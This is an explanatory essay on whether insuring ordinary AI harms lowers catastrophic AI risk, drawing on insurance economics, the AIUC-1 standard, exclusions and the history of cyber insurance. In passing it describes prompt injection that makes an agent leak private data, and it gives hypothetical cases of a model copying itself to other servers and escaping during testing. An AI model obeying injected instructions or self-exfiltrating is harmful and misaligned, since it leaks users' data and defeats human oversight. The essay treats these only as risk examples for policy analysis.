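# Whether insuring ordinary AI harms lowers the risk of AI catastrophe

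## What insurers cover, and how cover could bear on catastrophe

Regulation by insurance is the idea that insurers, in protecting their own money, make the firms they insure more careful. Legal scholars have proposed it for frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. An insurer can pay for a chatbot's bad advice, and perhaps for a software failure that grounds an airline, but no insurer could pay for the collapse of a society, and human extinction would leave no one to pay. An insurer can lose no more than everything it has, so a disaster that ends civilisation would cost it no more than one that bankrupts it. The case for insurance as a guard against catastrophe therefore depends on whether the precautions developers take to get cheaper cover for ordinary failures also make catastrophe less likely.

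### The working parts of a policy

Liability insurance covers what a firm owes to people it has harmed. If a company's AI agent wipes a client's records and the client wins damages in court, the company's insurer pays them. The company pays the insurer a regular premium, which depends on how likely and how large the insurer expects such payments to be. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts typical premiums for technology firms' professional liability at 0.3 to 3 per cent of the maximum payout, so a software firm with $10 million of cover might pay between $30,000 and $300,000 a year.

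That maximum is the policy limit. Under a limit of $5 million per claim, a data breach that brings fifty lawsuits still costs the insurer $5 million at most. An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from cover. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and critical infrastructure failure, so a developer whose agent blacked out a city would probably face the claims without insurance. Underwriting is how an insurer judges a risk, decides whether to take it, and sets the price and conditions. A cyber insurer's underwriter, for instance, may turn away any client whose staff log in with only a password.

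Moral hazard is the drop in care when someone else bears the loss. For example, a developer that knows its insurer will pay for an agent's mistakes may skip the last week of testing. Insurers counter this with deductibles (the first slice of each loss, which the customer pays), inspections, discounts for good practice, and refusal to pay after gross negligence. The harm they prevent in these ways is their regulatory effect, which is a net effect only when it exceeds the moral hazard that the cover creates. It can change a firm's care level, meaning how cautiously the firm does something (as when a driver drives more gently), or its activity level, meaning how much of it the firm does (as when a driver drives fewer miles).

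Trout infers from this that insurers can help only where something has already led firms to take too little care. A firm that bore the full cost of the harm it did, and judged that cost correctly, would take the right amount of care without an insurer. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, which did not fund the research.

### Firms that could not pay

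The textbook example of a firm that takes too little care is the judgment-proof firm, which has too few assets to pay the damages it could owe. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in assets has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage, and $1 million a year of extra testing would halve that chance. The testing would reduce expected damage by $5 million a year, five times what it costs. But the start-up can lose no more than its $50 million, so the testing would save it only $250,000 a year in expectation, a quarter of the cost.

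If the law requires the start-up to carry $1 billion of liability cover, a fair premium is $10 million without the testing and $5 million with it, so the start-up tests. This works only if the insurer can see the testing and price it, and a legislature makes the cover compulsory. A firm whose own expected loss is $500,000 a year has no reason to spend $10 million on insurance voluntarily.

The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, whose model Trout discusses, point out that owners of a bankrupt firm lose its future profits as well as its present assets. A firm with little cash but good prospects may therefore take more care than its present assets alone would suggest. But when poor profits are the more likely cause of failure, the model implies that the firm takes even less care than a judgment-proof firm would. An AI start-up that is spending its investors' money quickly looks more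 like this second case.

Trout examined whether AI developers are judgment-proof by asking whether each could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, with net assets in the hundreds of billions, clearly could. Most of the smaller start-ups could not, and for OpenAI and Anthropic the answer depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. These assessments rest on finances from mid-2025, when OpenAI's latest valuation was $300 billion. In September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A valuation is not cash, and an accident bad enough to produce a $20 billion judgment would lower it. Still, the growth supports Trout's conclusion that, at this scale, judgment-proofness is not the main reason the large developers take too little care. That conclusion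 surprised Trout and ran against Trout's earlier work.

For losses far above that scale, the problem returns for everyone. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) calls this an extreme judgment-proof problem. A 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss means expected damage of $10 billion a year, but an insurer with a $20 billion limit expects to pay only $20 million of that. Even a perfectly priced policy would charge the developer for only one five-hundredth of the expected damage. A government insurer could cover larger losses, but Trout concedes that governments are judgment-proof too if the loss is human extinction.

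### Three bands of loss

AI losses can be sorted by who could pay for them. An insurable harm, also called a sub-catastrophic harm, is a loss small and definite enough for a court to award damages and an insurer to pay them. Within this range, Trout calls accidents above roughly $100 million "catastrophic", and people in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about that amount. The range extends to about $20 billion. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, cover a few billion dollars, and some companies stack several of them. The $20 billion estimate is based on one author's reading of the market, and the true figure could differ a good deal, but the order of magnitude is right.

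| Band | Size of one event | AI example | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Up to about $100 million | A chatbot invents a company policy and a customer relies on it | The developer or its ordinary insurers |
| Large but insurable | About $100 million to $20 billion | A coding agent puts a bug into a core technology platform and services fail widely | Insurers, through very large policies |
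| Uninsurable | Beyond that, up to human extinction | Developers lose control of a system and a society collapses | Nobody |

Neither border is exact. Alphabet could pay a $50 billion judgment out of its own assets, so some companies could still pay for losses slightly above the insurers' ceiling. Insurers will also cover much less for AI today than they could in principle. Those who spoke to Trout talked of charging premiums of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover against AI catastrophes. Trout expects that nobody would offer much more than $500 million unless the government stepped in. OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy enough cover for the lawsuits they face, according to Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, although a few start-ups and established insurers now sell policies for smaller AI failures.

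Some events from outside AI give a sense of the scale. NotPetya, a malware attack that spread around the world in 2017, cost roughly $10 billion, of which insurers bore about $3 billion. That loss falls in the middle band, and insurers absorbed it easily. Trout reports that American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 per cent of their premiums in claims that year, less than in the years before. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which began with a faulty update to security software, cost some tens of billions worldwide, but early estimates of the insured part ran from $400 million to $1.5 billion. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many of them then restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it until the American government stepped in. Insurers could pay more than the $20 billion ceiling on a single company's cover because the losses fell on many policies. The Covid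 pandemic cost the United States alone roughly $16 trillion, in the estimate that Trout uses, which is 800 times that ceiling and about fifteen times the whole surplus that American property and casualty insurers hold against claims.

These comparisons are about size only. The insurers who paid for NotPetya losses were mostly the victims' insurers, and the attackers paid no premiums. An AI developer's liability insurer would instead cover the firm that caused the loss.

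Much of the disagreement over insurance and "catastrophic" AI risk comes from people using the word for losses of different sizes. In Trout's article, a catastrophe starts at $100 million, so a fatal plane crash qualifies. The same article cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who in 2023 put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. Covid cost the United States 160,000 times the $100 million threshold, and civilisation would survive several Covids. One writer who says that insurers are good at managing catastrophic risk and another who says that no insurer can cover it may therefore both be right.

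A single argument can also slide between bands. Trout holds that insurers are well suited to rare and severe risks because they cannot wait for claims data to pile up and must study the causes in advance. The best evidence for this comes from commercial nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. That is an impressive record for the middle band. But the AI dangers to which Trout applies the argument, such as bioterrorism and systems that escape their makers' control, range from the middle band far into the uninsurable one. The nuclear record is little evidence of how insurers would treat the part above their limits.

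### From a claim to a catastrophe

For the insurance of ordinary AI failures to lower uninsurable risk, four things have to be true.

1. Harm leads to liability: when an AI system injures somebody, the law makes the developer pay.
2. Liability leads to a premium that varies with the developer's practice, so that a careful developer pays less than a careless one.
3. The premium changes the practice.
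4. The changed practice also lowers uninsurable risk.

People in the debate differ over which link they dispute or try to fix. The most optimistic view, that ordinary insurance makes developers safer overall, is right only if all the links more or less hold already.

Harm often doesn't lead to liability. Some harms are too diffuse for anyone to sue over. Trout's example is the slow closing of American newsrooms, to which social media algorithms contributed by an amount no court could measure. Other harms, such as asbestos disease, surface decades later, when the firm may no longer exist. Insurers can also weaken the link between harm and liability, because good lawyers reduce what a client owes just as good engineers do. Trout notes that after some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, for fear of creating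 evidence of negligence. Trout proposes liability without proof of fault, along with mandatory disclosure.

No court will sit after an uninsurable catastrophe to hold the developer liable. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, proposes that courts act earlier by adding punitive damages, meaning damages beyond what the victim lost, when smaller harms are correlated with uninsurable risk. A developer would then pay for the disaster it nearly caused. Trout doubts that courts could estimate this correlation consistently. The proposal also works only if such smaller harms occur first, so it still depends on a connection between small and large failures.

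According to Trout, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue, largely from the record of cyber insurance, that liability is unlikely to produce premiums that reward AI developers for reducing risk. Trout partly agrees, and expects insurers to rely on crude proxies such as company size, scale of deployment and economic sector when they cannot judge how well a developer tests its models. Such premiums would not make developers more careful, but would discourage activity, rather like a tax on scale. Trout considers this a real benefit because competition may be driving developers to deploy too much, too fast. But these premiums might miss much of the danger. One of Trout's examples of a catastrophic accident is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing, before it has any customers, and a premium based on sales would barely reflect that risk.

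Whether a premium changes a developer's behaviour depends partly on its size relative to the developer's budget. OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion on research and development in 2024. At 3 per cent, the top of the usual range for professional liability, a $100 million policy costs $3 million a year, less than a thousandth of that budget. A discount on that premium would not change a developer's research priorities. A $2 billion policy at 10 per cent would cost $200 million, or 4 per cent of the 2024 budget, which executives would notice. This is one argument for concentrating insurance on the largest insurable losses. Advocates of this approach, including Trout, also want the law to require that cover and to bar developers from buying it from a captive, an insurer owned by the firm it insures. Google and Microsoft already have captives, and premiums put little pressure on a company that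 pays them to its own insurer.

Besides setting prices, insurers can make safeguards a condition of cover. Business customers practically require a developer to hold general liability and cyber cover before signing a contract, so such a condition has more influence than the size of the premium suggests.

The remaining step is from safer practice to lower uninsurable risk. The disagreement here is of a different kind, because no change in the law can create this link if it does not exist. Trout addresses it in one conditional sentence, which says that reducing catastrophic risks below the existential level should reduce existential risks to the extent that the two are correlated, but does not estimate the correlation. Those who think civilisation-scale disasters would have separate causes that never show up in insurance claims expect it to be close to zero.

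One can express the disagreement as the elasticity of uninsurable risk, which is the percentage by which uninsurable risk falls when a precaution cuts an insurable harm by one per cent. If a precaution cuts an insurable harm by 20 per cent and the elasticity is 0.1, uninsurable risk falls by 2 per cent. The elasticity will differ between precautions. A filter that stops a model from reproducing copyrighted text is worth a lot to an insurer but has an elasticity of about zero. Tight control over which computers an AI agent can reach might prevent both an expensive data leak and the agent's escape. If a developer moved its engineers from research on deceptive models to copyright filters because the filters lowered its premium, the elasticity would be negative.

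## The case that ordinary insurance makes developers safer overall

Optimists expect most of what insurers would ask of AI developers to reduce the risk of catastrophe as well as ordinary harms. The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue set out the general theory of how insurers reduce risk in 2012. An insurer pays for accidents, so it has a reason to prevent them. It also sees the claims of thousands of customers, so it often knows more about prevention than a government regulator does.

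Trout, Dattani and Kvist apply the theory to AI in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. They argue that insurers gain when businesses adopt AI, because every adopter is a possible customer, and that insurers keep more of their premiums when the AI works safely. Trout describes these motives in more detail. Lower risk allows lower premiums, which win customers. Every accident an insurer prevents after selling a policy saves it money. Large companies buy insurance partly for the safety advice that comes with it, or to prove that they are reliable suppliers. An insurer that cannot tell careful applicants from careless ones will attract too many careless ones, so it has to learn what good practice looks like.

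Kvist and Dattani founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up where Trout works. According to Fortune (2025), Kvist was previously the first product hire at Anthropic, and Dattani was chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that evaluated OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. They probably know more about catastrophic AI risk than most insurers do, but their company also earns more if businesses accept the argument.

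Besides the judgment-proof problem, Trout gives four reasons to think that developers take too little care on their own. They are racing for a market that could be worth trillions of dollars. Safety research costs one developer money but helps all its rivals. A serious accident would turn the public against every AI company, as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident turned it against nuclear power, so each company would like the others to pay to prevent one. Finally, young companies tend to neglect unlikely but severe dangers, and the company racing hardest probably underestimates them most.

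An insurer can correct some of this because it covers many firms at once. Trout's example is a fire-resistant house, which protects the neighbours as well as the owner. A company that insures the whole street takes into account the neighbours' benefit, which the owner ignores. An insurer with a thousand customers using the same AI model is in a similar position, because a safer model would prevent losses at all of them.

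The argument is good, partly because none of the four reasons applies only to small accidents. A developer that is too optimistic about data leaks is probably too optimistic about losing control of its systems. But the insurer has no financial stake in losses above the policy limit, so whether it makes those losses less likely depends on which practices it asks for.

### Fires, light bulbs, cars and factories

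Optimists rely heavily on history. Philadelphia's population grew tenfold in the 1700s, and its tightly packed wooden houses often burned. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded the Philadelphia Contributionship, a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders. According to Trout and colleagues, it encouraged brick construction, spread advice on fire prevention and improved firefighting equipment. They give no figure for how much fire damage fell. Still, this precedent is the closest to a rare disaster, since a fire that destroys a district usually begins in one building, and brick walls guard against both. Preventing small fires therefore presumably did much to prevent large ones.

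When electricity brought new fire hazards, insurers funded Underwriters' Laboratories to study them, write standards and certify products such as light bulbs. Fire underwriters also founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and state and local governments almost always turn its model codes into law, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) from CSIS, a Washington think tank. This matters for AI because laws also bind firms that never buy insurance.

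One argument is that car insurers contributed to a 90 per cent fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. In 1959 they founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rated cars on crash protection and lobbied for airbags. But the institute cannot explain the whole fall, because more than half the century had passed by then. Deaths per mile also don't reflect how much people drive. If driving grows more than tenfold while deaths per mile fall by 90 per cent, total deaths rise. An AI insurer could likewise make each use of a model safer, but total harm could still rise if the number of uses grew much faster.

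Workplace injury rates fell by 50 per cent between 1926 and 1945. American states had made employers clearly liable for injuries in the 1910s, and Trout credits the fall to the inspectors and safety engineers that insurers then provided. But the Depression and the Second World War also changed who worked and what jobs they did, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to insurers.

Car crashes and factory injuries happen every day, so insurers could count them and see which precautions worked. Nobody can learn about human extinction that way. These two cases are decent evidence that insurers reduce frequent harms, but they provide almost no evidence about rare disasters. Optimists also cite nuclear insurance, which is more relevant to rare disasters but involves specialised insurers and very large losses rather than ordinary business cover.

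### What insurers can ask of an AI company

An insurer's most direct way to improve safety is to require customers to meet a safety standard before it covers them. According to CSIS, AIUC requires certification against its own standard, AIUC-1, with outside evaluations every quarter. Vendors accept this because their own customers expect them to be insured.

An insurance condition could also reduce larger risks if it limits what an AI agent can reach. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) think that agents able to read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside world need better controls before insurers cover them. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page that make such an agent send out the private data, which is called prompt injection. If insurers refused to cover any agent with all three abilities, that would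 help prevent such thefts and leave a misbehaving agent with fewer ways to act on the world.

However, insurers and customers may care more about other things. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to cover customers' copyright claims over its Copilot tools, and within months developers including OpenAI and Adobe had made similar promises. Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that the market spreads good practice quickly, but the practice that spread was protection against copyright claims, which does nothing about catastrophe.

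Risk-based premiums work best where the insurer can measure the failure. Munich Re, a large German insurer, agrees a target error rate with the customer and pays if the AI does worse, which rewards accuracy. A more accurate tool is less likely to make an expensive mistake, but its owner may also trust it with more decisions, so uninsurable risk could rise or fall.

For most AI failures, insurers cannot yet base premiums on how careful a company is. The amounts at stake when an AI makes false statements have ranged from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada had to pay to a $110 million claim against Google. Premiums that varied with an agent's permissions would be more useful. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI's Hidden Ceiling?* suggests that cover and premiums may come to depend on permission controls, human approval, monitoring and audit trails. These measures could also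 help people notice or stop an agent that was doing something far more harmful than making an ordering mistake.

Audits and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) let insurers check for weaknesses themselves. Armilla, a specialist AI insurer, tests models for vulnerabilities before it covers them, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). Harbor, a newer start-up, plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

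Trout argues that insurers can learn about AI faster than they learned about nuclear power, because testing a live model until it fails is cheap. But testers need access to the model. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, its model with strong hacking abilities, and CSIS cites the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re's conclusion that underwriters cannot evaluate such models. Insurers also have little reason to test for harms they exclude from coverage. A red team looking for hallucinations (made-up facts) may never check whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

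Refusing claims is a cruder way to encourage care. If a policy required human approval for an agent's large payments and the customer switched that step off, the insurer could refuse to pay for the agent's mistake. The risk of refusal gives the customer a reason to keep a person in charge, which could also help prevent loss of control. A blanket exclusion doesn't encourage care, because careful customers lose cover too.

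Losing cover might still reduce activity. In 2012 American and European governments stopped most tankers from carrying Iranian oil by cutting off their liability insurance, since nearly all major oil ports turn away ships without it. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, expects insurers' retreat from AI to push companies towards safety standards in a similar way. But businesses face no equivalent check on whether their chatbots are covered. Erin Kenneally, an insurance specialist interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), thinks most companies don't know that they have lost cover. If she is right, the loss gives them no reason to be more careful.

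The remaining tools are safety research and lobbying. Car insurers worked on headlight design and lobbied for airbags, and both efforts helped people they didn't insure. The closest equivalent in AI is *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report by 37 authors from AIUC, established insurers and brokers, Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere. It proposes eight things the market needs, including incident data, catastrophe modelling, standards and monitoring. None of the eight is engineering research on making models safe, though standards and incident data could guide such research.

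The insurers' proposals also include a voluntary, anonymous database of AI incidents at the American standards agency NIST, modelled on the one to which pilots report near misses. This may be the proposal most relevant to uninsurable risk, if we can learn about large incidents from small ones. When insurers themselves have approached regulators, however, they have mostly asked for permission to exclude AI from their policies.

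### What one insurance standard requires

AIUC-1 is the most developed example of an insurer's conditions for AI. It sets 49 requirements for AI agents in six domains, according to *The AI Agent Security Standard. Now Enforceable as Code* by Aguardic, a company that sells compliance software. Seven cover data and privacy, nine security, twelve safety and two society, which leaves 19 for reliability and accountability. The table sorts the main requirements by whether they concern only ordinary failures. The sorting is a judgment, and a few of them could go in either column.

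| Domain | Concerns ordinary failures only | Could also bear on dangerous capabilities or loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Policies for customers' inputs and outputs; protection of trade secrets, personal data and intellectual property; no leaks between customers | Limits on the data an agent can reach |
| Security | Prevention of automated scraping; limits on how much an output reveals | Outside red-teaming; detection and filtering of hostile inputs; blocks on unauthorised actions; access controls; a secure environment for the agent |
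| Safety | Filters for offensive content, biased output and risky advice | Harm categories with severity levels; human review of high-risk outputs; controls that let a user pause, stop or redirect the agent |
| Reliability | Tests for hallucinations | Tests for unauthorised tool calls, meaning uses of other software without permission |
| Accountability | Checks on vendors | Formal approvals with named people responsible; plans for AI failures |
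| Society | None | Safeguards against cyberattacks; safeguards against catastrophic misuse |

Only the two society requirements address dangerous capabilities by name. Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Societal Safety Controls* describes software that meets them by detecting malware, instructions for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and plans for mass harm. These filters are worth having, but would-be terrorists can choose which AI system to ask. If a hundred certified customer-service agents refuse and one uncertified general-purpose model helps, the risk has hardly changed. To reduce misuse, a standard needs to cover the most capable models, but their developers have the least need of AIUC's certificate.

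The optimists' best support in AIUC-1 is the set of requirements that limit an agent's actions. These make up a sizeable part of the standard, and commercial customers want them anyway, because an agent that deletes files or sends unauthorised payments costs money. But AIUC-1 certifies agents that businesses build or adopt, so it would do little about a model that escaped during its developer's own tests.

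The standard's independence is another weak point. arc42's *AIUC-1* page describes it as a commercial initiative of a single small company. AIUC both certifies and insures agents, according to Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. A certifier that also pays claims has a reason to be strict that an ordinary auditor lacks, to the extent that its own money is at stake. But it would be strict about the harms it expects to lead to claims, and few claims will involve biological weapons.

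### Who has cover in late 2026

The AI insurance market is small and mainly serves businesses that use AI or build products on other companies' models. Armilla, backed by Lloyd's of London syndicates, offers cover of up to $25 million, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. Testudo covers medium-sized and large businesses against lawsuits over generative AI. CFC, a specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. Munich Re insures both companies that design models and companies that use them. AXA XL has covered some risks of generative AI since 2024, but only for firms that develop or deploy their own models, which excludes businesses that just use ChatGPT.

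Many large insurers are securing the right to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, issued three exclusion forms that took effect in January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI. AI Central's *The coverage gap* explains that CG 40 48 removes only the coverage for personal and advertising injury. The third, CG 35 08, applies to liability for products and completed work, according to The National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*.

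More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. CSIS, citing press reports, says state regulators approved over 80 per cent of the requests. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG were among those that filed, though AIG has no current plans to use its exclusion. W.R. Berkley proposed wording that removes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff mentioned AI. In *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, Lucas (2026) reported in November that exclusions were still spreading through general and professional liability policies.

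Insurers have withdrawn from AI risks less than a count by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, suggests. The association compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight lines of corporate insurance and marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, but a company needs only one of its policies to cover a given loss. Discrimination by an AI hiring tool, for example, is still insurable under employment practices cover. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and conclude that insurers are adding cover for some types of AI risk and removing it for others. They relied on insurers' public claims about their cover, which may be more generous than the contracts.

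The bigger problem for the optimists is silent cover, meaning cover under an old policy that neither includes nor excludes AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* classes more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents as silent. An insurer that has never asked about a customer's agents does not reward the customer for controlling them. If the customer knows it is covered, the likely result is moral hazard, with no pressure from the insurer to take care. Replacing silent cover with exclusions could therefore make companies more careful, provided they know about the exclusions. Replacing it with priced cover would be better still, but priced cover has limits of $25 million to $50 million.

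The largest developers are mostly outside this market. OpenAI has reportedly secured cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, five times OpenAI's reported limit, from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly explored captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover.

Insurers could still influence these developers through their customers, but contracts limit how much of a customer's loss the developer has to cover. OpenAI's standard terms cap what it owes a business customer at the previous twelve months' fees, and other developers have similar terms, with an exception for copyright. Suppose a company pays OpenAI $200,000 a year and a faulty model costs it $10 million. The company can recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI, and either its insurer or the company itself bears the rest. The insurer will then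 raise the company's premium, even though the company cannot retrain the model. The company could switch to a safer developer, but there are only a handful to choose from, and CSIS finds that even large customers often accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers.

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars, think the worries about insuring AI are exaggerated and that a dedicated market will grow, as one did for cyber risk. They may well be right about the market's size. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also expects coverage limits in the billions to be achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates. But its authors, a group that includes AIUC and several insurers, treat biological weapons, collapsing infrastructure and loss of control as a separate problem. They think these catastrophic risks will need purpose-built instruments, such as a mutual for frontier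 developers or a government backstop, rather than ordinary cover alone.

### Independent verification

Most of these difficulties are worse because insurers cannot see how companies build and use AI. One proposed remedy is an independent verification organisation, a licensed body that checks AI systems against measurable standards. The non-profit Fathom developed the idea, sponsored the California bill to adopt it, and sponsored the CSIS research that recommends it. In principle, an insurer could offer a lower premium to a company with a good report, much as home insurers do for homes with an approved alarm.

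Connecticut enacted a pilot in June 2026. From July 2027 the state may license up to five verification bodies, and their findings will carry weight in civil lawsuits. California followed on 9 September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to set the criteria for verification bodies.

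The second law, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to hire a verifier. Developers who do may pay market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, though a verifier that often fails its clients may still attract fewer of them. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is relevant but does not settle the case. Before the law passed, CSIS described a bill under which certification would shield companies from liability. The final version offers much less protection, so developers have less reason to pay for an audit.

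An earlier draft of SB 813 might have done more about severe risks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a state commission that would have written an "advanced safety standard" covering foreseeable misuse and the adequacy of safeguards. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and its standards, and BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the change. Verifiers will now propose their own methods. They could test for loss of control, but a developer who wants a lower premium or a better defence in court will mostly pay for tests of the harms that lead to lawsuits.

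Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for something stricter in a June 2026 essay quoted in the committee's analysis. He proposed that qualified third parties conduct compulsory tests of the most powerful models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. These tests would address uninsurable risk directly, whether or not insurers lowered premiums for passing.

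## Whether premiums follow safety: cyber insurance, fuel tanks and oil wells

Insurers can make AI developers safer only if they treat careful and careless developers differently. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy at the Fletcher School, doubt that insurers will do this, even for ordinary failures. If they are right, insurance would put no pressure on developers, so it would hardly matter whether small and large failures share causes.

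In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff predict that insurers will set AI premiums by crude measures such as a company's size and industry. Such premiums can keep an insurer solvent, but a developer that doubled its spending on safety would pay the same amount, so its insurance would give it no reason to keep spending. Schwarcz and Wolff base this prediction mainly on cyber insurance, which covers companies against hacking and data theft and which people once hoped would also reduce risk.

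### What became of cyber insurance

In 2002 California passed a law that made companies report thefts of personal data. People who learned that a company had lost their data could sue it, and insurers began to sell cover for the lawsuits. A 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute put the average breached firm's legal costs at $1.07 million, more than it spent investigating the breach ($990,000) or notifying victims ($170,000).

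In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a roundtable in Washington on how to grow the cyber insurance market, which it hoped would improve security. Insurers saw claims from many companies, so they could learn which security tools stopped attacks and offer discounts to customers who used them. They also renewed policies every year, whereas a regulator could take many years to pass one rule. Supporters were thinking of fire insurance, which gives people a reason to install smoke detectors and sprinklers.

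The cyber insurance market did grow, and Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, value it at $16.5 billion in the United States alone. Schwarcz and Wolff don't dispute the growth, but they complain that insurers never identified a set of best practices or used discounts to spread them. A large market proves that customers want cover and that insurers can make money selling it, but some customers may want cover because it is easier than fixing their security.

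Part of the problem was that insurers lacked data. Companies had to report thefts of personal information but not most other attacks, which they kept quiet to protect their reputations. Attackers also changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. In 2019 and 2020, claims for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, rose far beyond what insurers had expected. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, report that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums in response.

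Trout thinks cyber insurers have priced their risks rather well. Between 2015 and 2017, only the worst-performing 5 per cent or so of the insurers that wrote the most complex policies paid out more in claims than they collected in premiums, and they usually recovered within a year or two. Trout blames the later surge on the Covid pandemic, which no insurer had priced in, and notes that premiums and losses have since returned to their earlier levels. The pandemic explains the losses of 2020 and 2021 better than it explains a surge that began in 2019. Still, Trout is probably right about the long-run average. The disagreement also matters less than it seems to, because an insurer can predict its total claims accurately while charging a careless company the same as a careful one. Trout concedes that accurate totals are weak evidence about individual prices.

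Insurers price individual companies' risk poorly because they rely mostly on questionnaires, with dozens of questions about encryption, software updates and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to a phone. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. Because the answers reveal so little, most insurers set prices by revenue and industry instead. Closer checks would also annoy customers, and Schwarcz and Wolff report that brokers and clients press insurers to keep the checks light.

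Small policies make this worse. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) examines 26 pricing schemes that insurers filed in California, all of which varied the price by revenue, industry or security controls. It also models what happens when customers lie about their controls to get a discount. In its data, an information firm had about a 1.5 per cent chance of a data breach each year, with a median loss of $170,000. Multiplying the two gives about $2,550 a year, which understates the expected loss because a few breaches cost far more than the median. An insurer that expects to pay a small customer a few thousand dollars a year cannot afford to send engineers to inspect the customer's computers.

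A cheaper method is to audit only the customers who make a claim. If an audit costs $20,000 and 1.5 per cent of customers claim, the insurer spends an average of $300 per customer instead of $20,000. Customers who know that an audit could void their claim have a reason to be honest about their safeguards. But the insurer discovers a missing safeguard only after the harm, which is tolerable for a data breach. The method is useless for a disaster that neither the insurer nor the customer would survive.

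### Findings that nobody writes down

Insurers should learn from every claim which safeguards failed, but in cyber insurance, lawyers sometimes prevent this. Communications between a client and its lawyer are privileged, so the other side in a lawsuit usually cannot demand to see them. Even so, the lawyers whom insurers supply after an attack may not want any findings recorded.

This makes sense for each company, because a written finding that it had ignored a warning could greatly increase a settlement, while much of the benefit of the lesson would go to other companies. But it leaves insurers with claims records that don't reliably show which safeguards were in place at the time of an attack, so they cannot work out which ones are worth a discount.

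Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to behave similarly, paying for legal advice and symbolic safeguards that lower the risk of losing a lawsuit but not the risk of harm. There are also precedents outside cyber insurance. Trout cites research by Shauhin Talesh (2015), which found that insurers covering discrimination claims mostly coached employers to avoid lawsuits rather than to run a healthy workplace. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith (2006) found that insurers of company directors often did little that could limit misconduct.

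The two sides largely agree that the remedy is to make companies disclose. Trout credits breach notification laws with turning cyber insurers and their customers back towards preventing harm, because the laws made incidents harder to hide. Schwarcz and Wolff want similar duties for AI, and they praise California's S.B. 53, signed in September 2025, for making large developers report their risks and safeguards. They are less interested in its penalties, which are capped at $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They point out that the United States did not pass a general law on reporting cyber incidents until 2022, two decades after California did, partly because officials had hoped insurers would collect the data.

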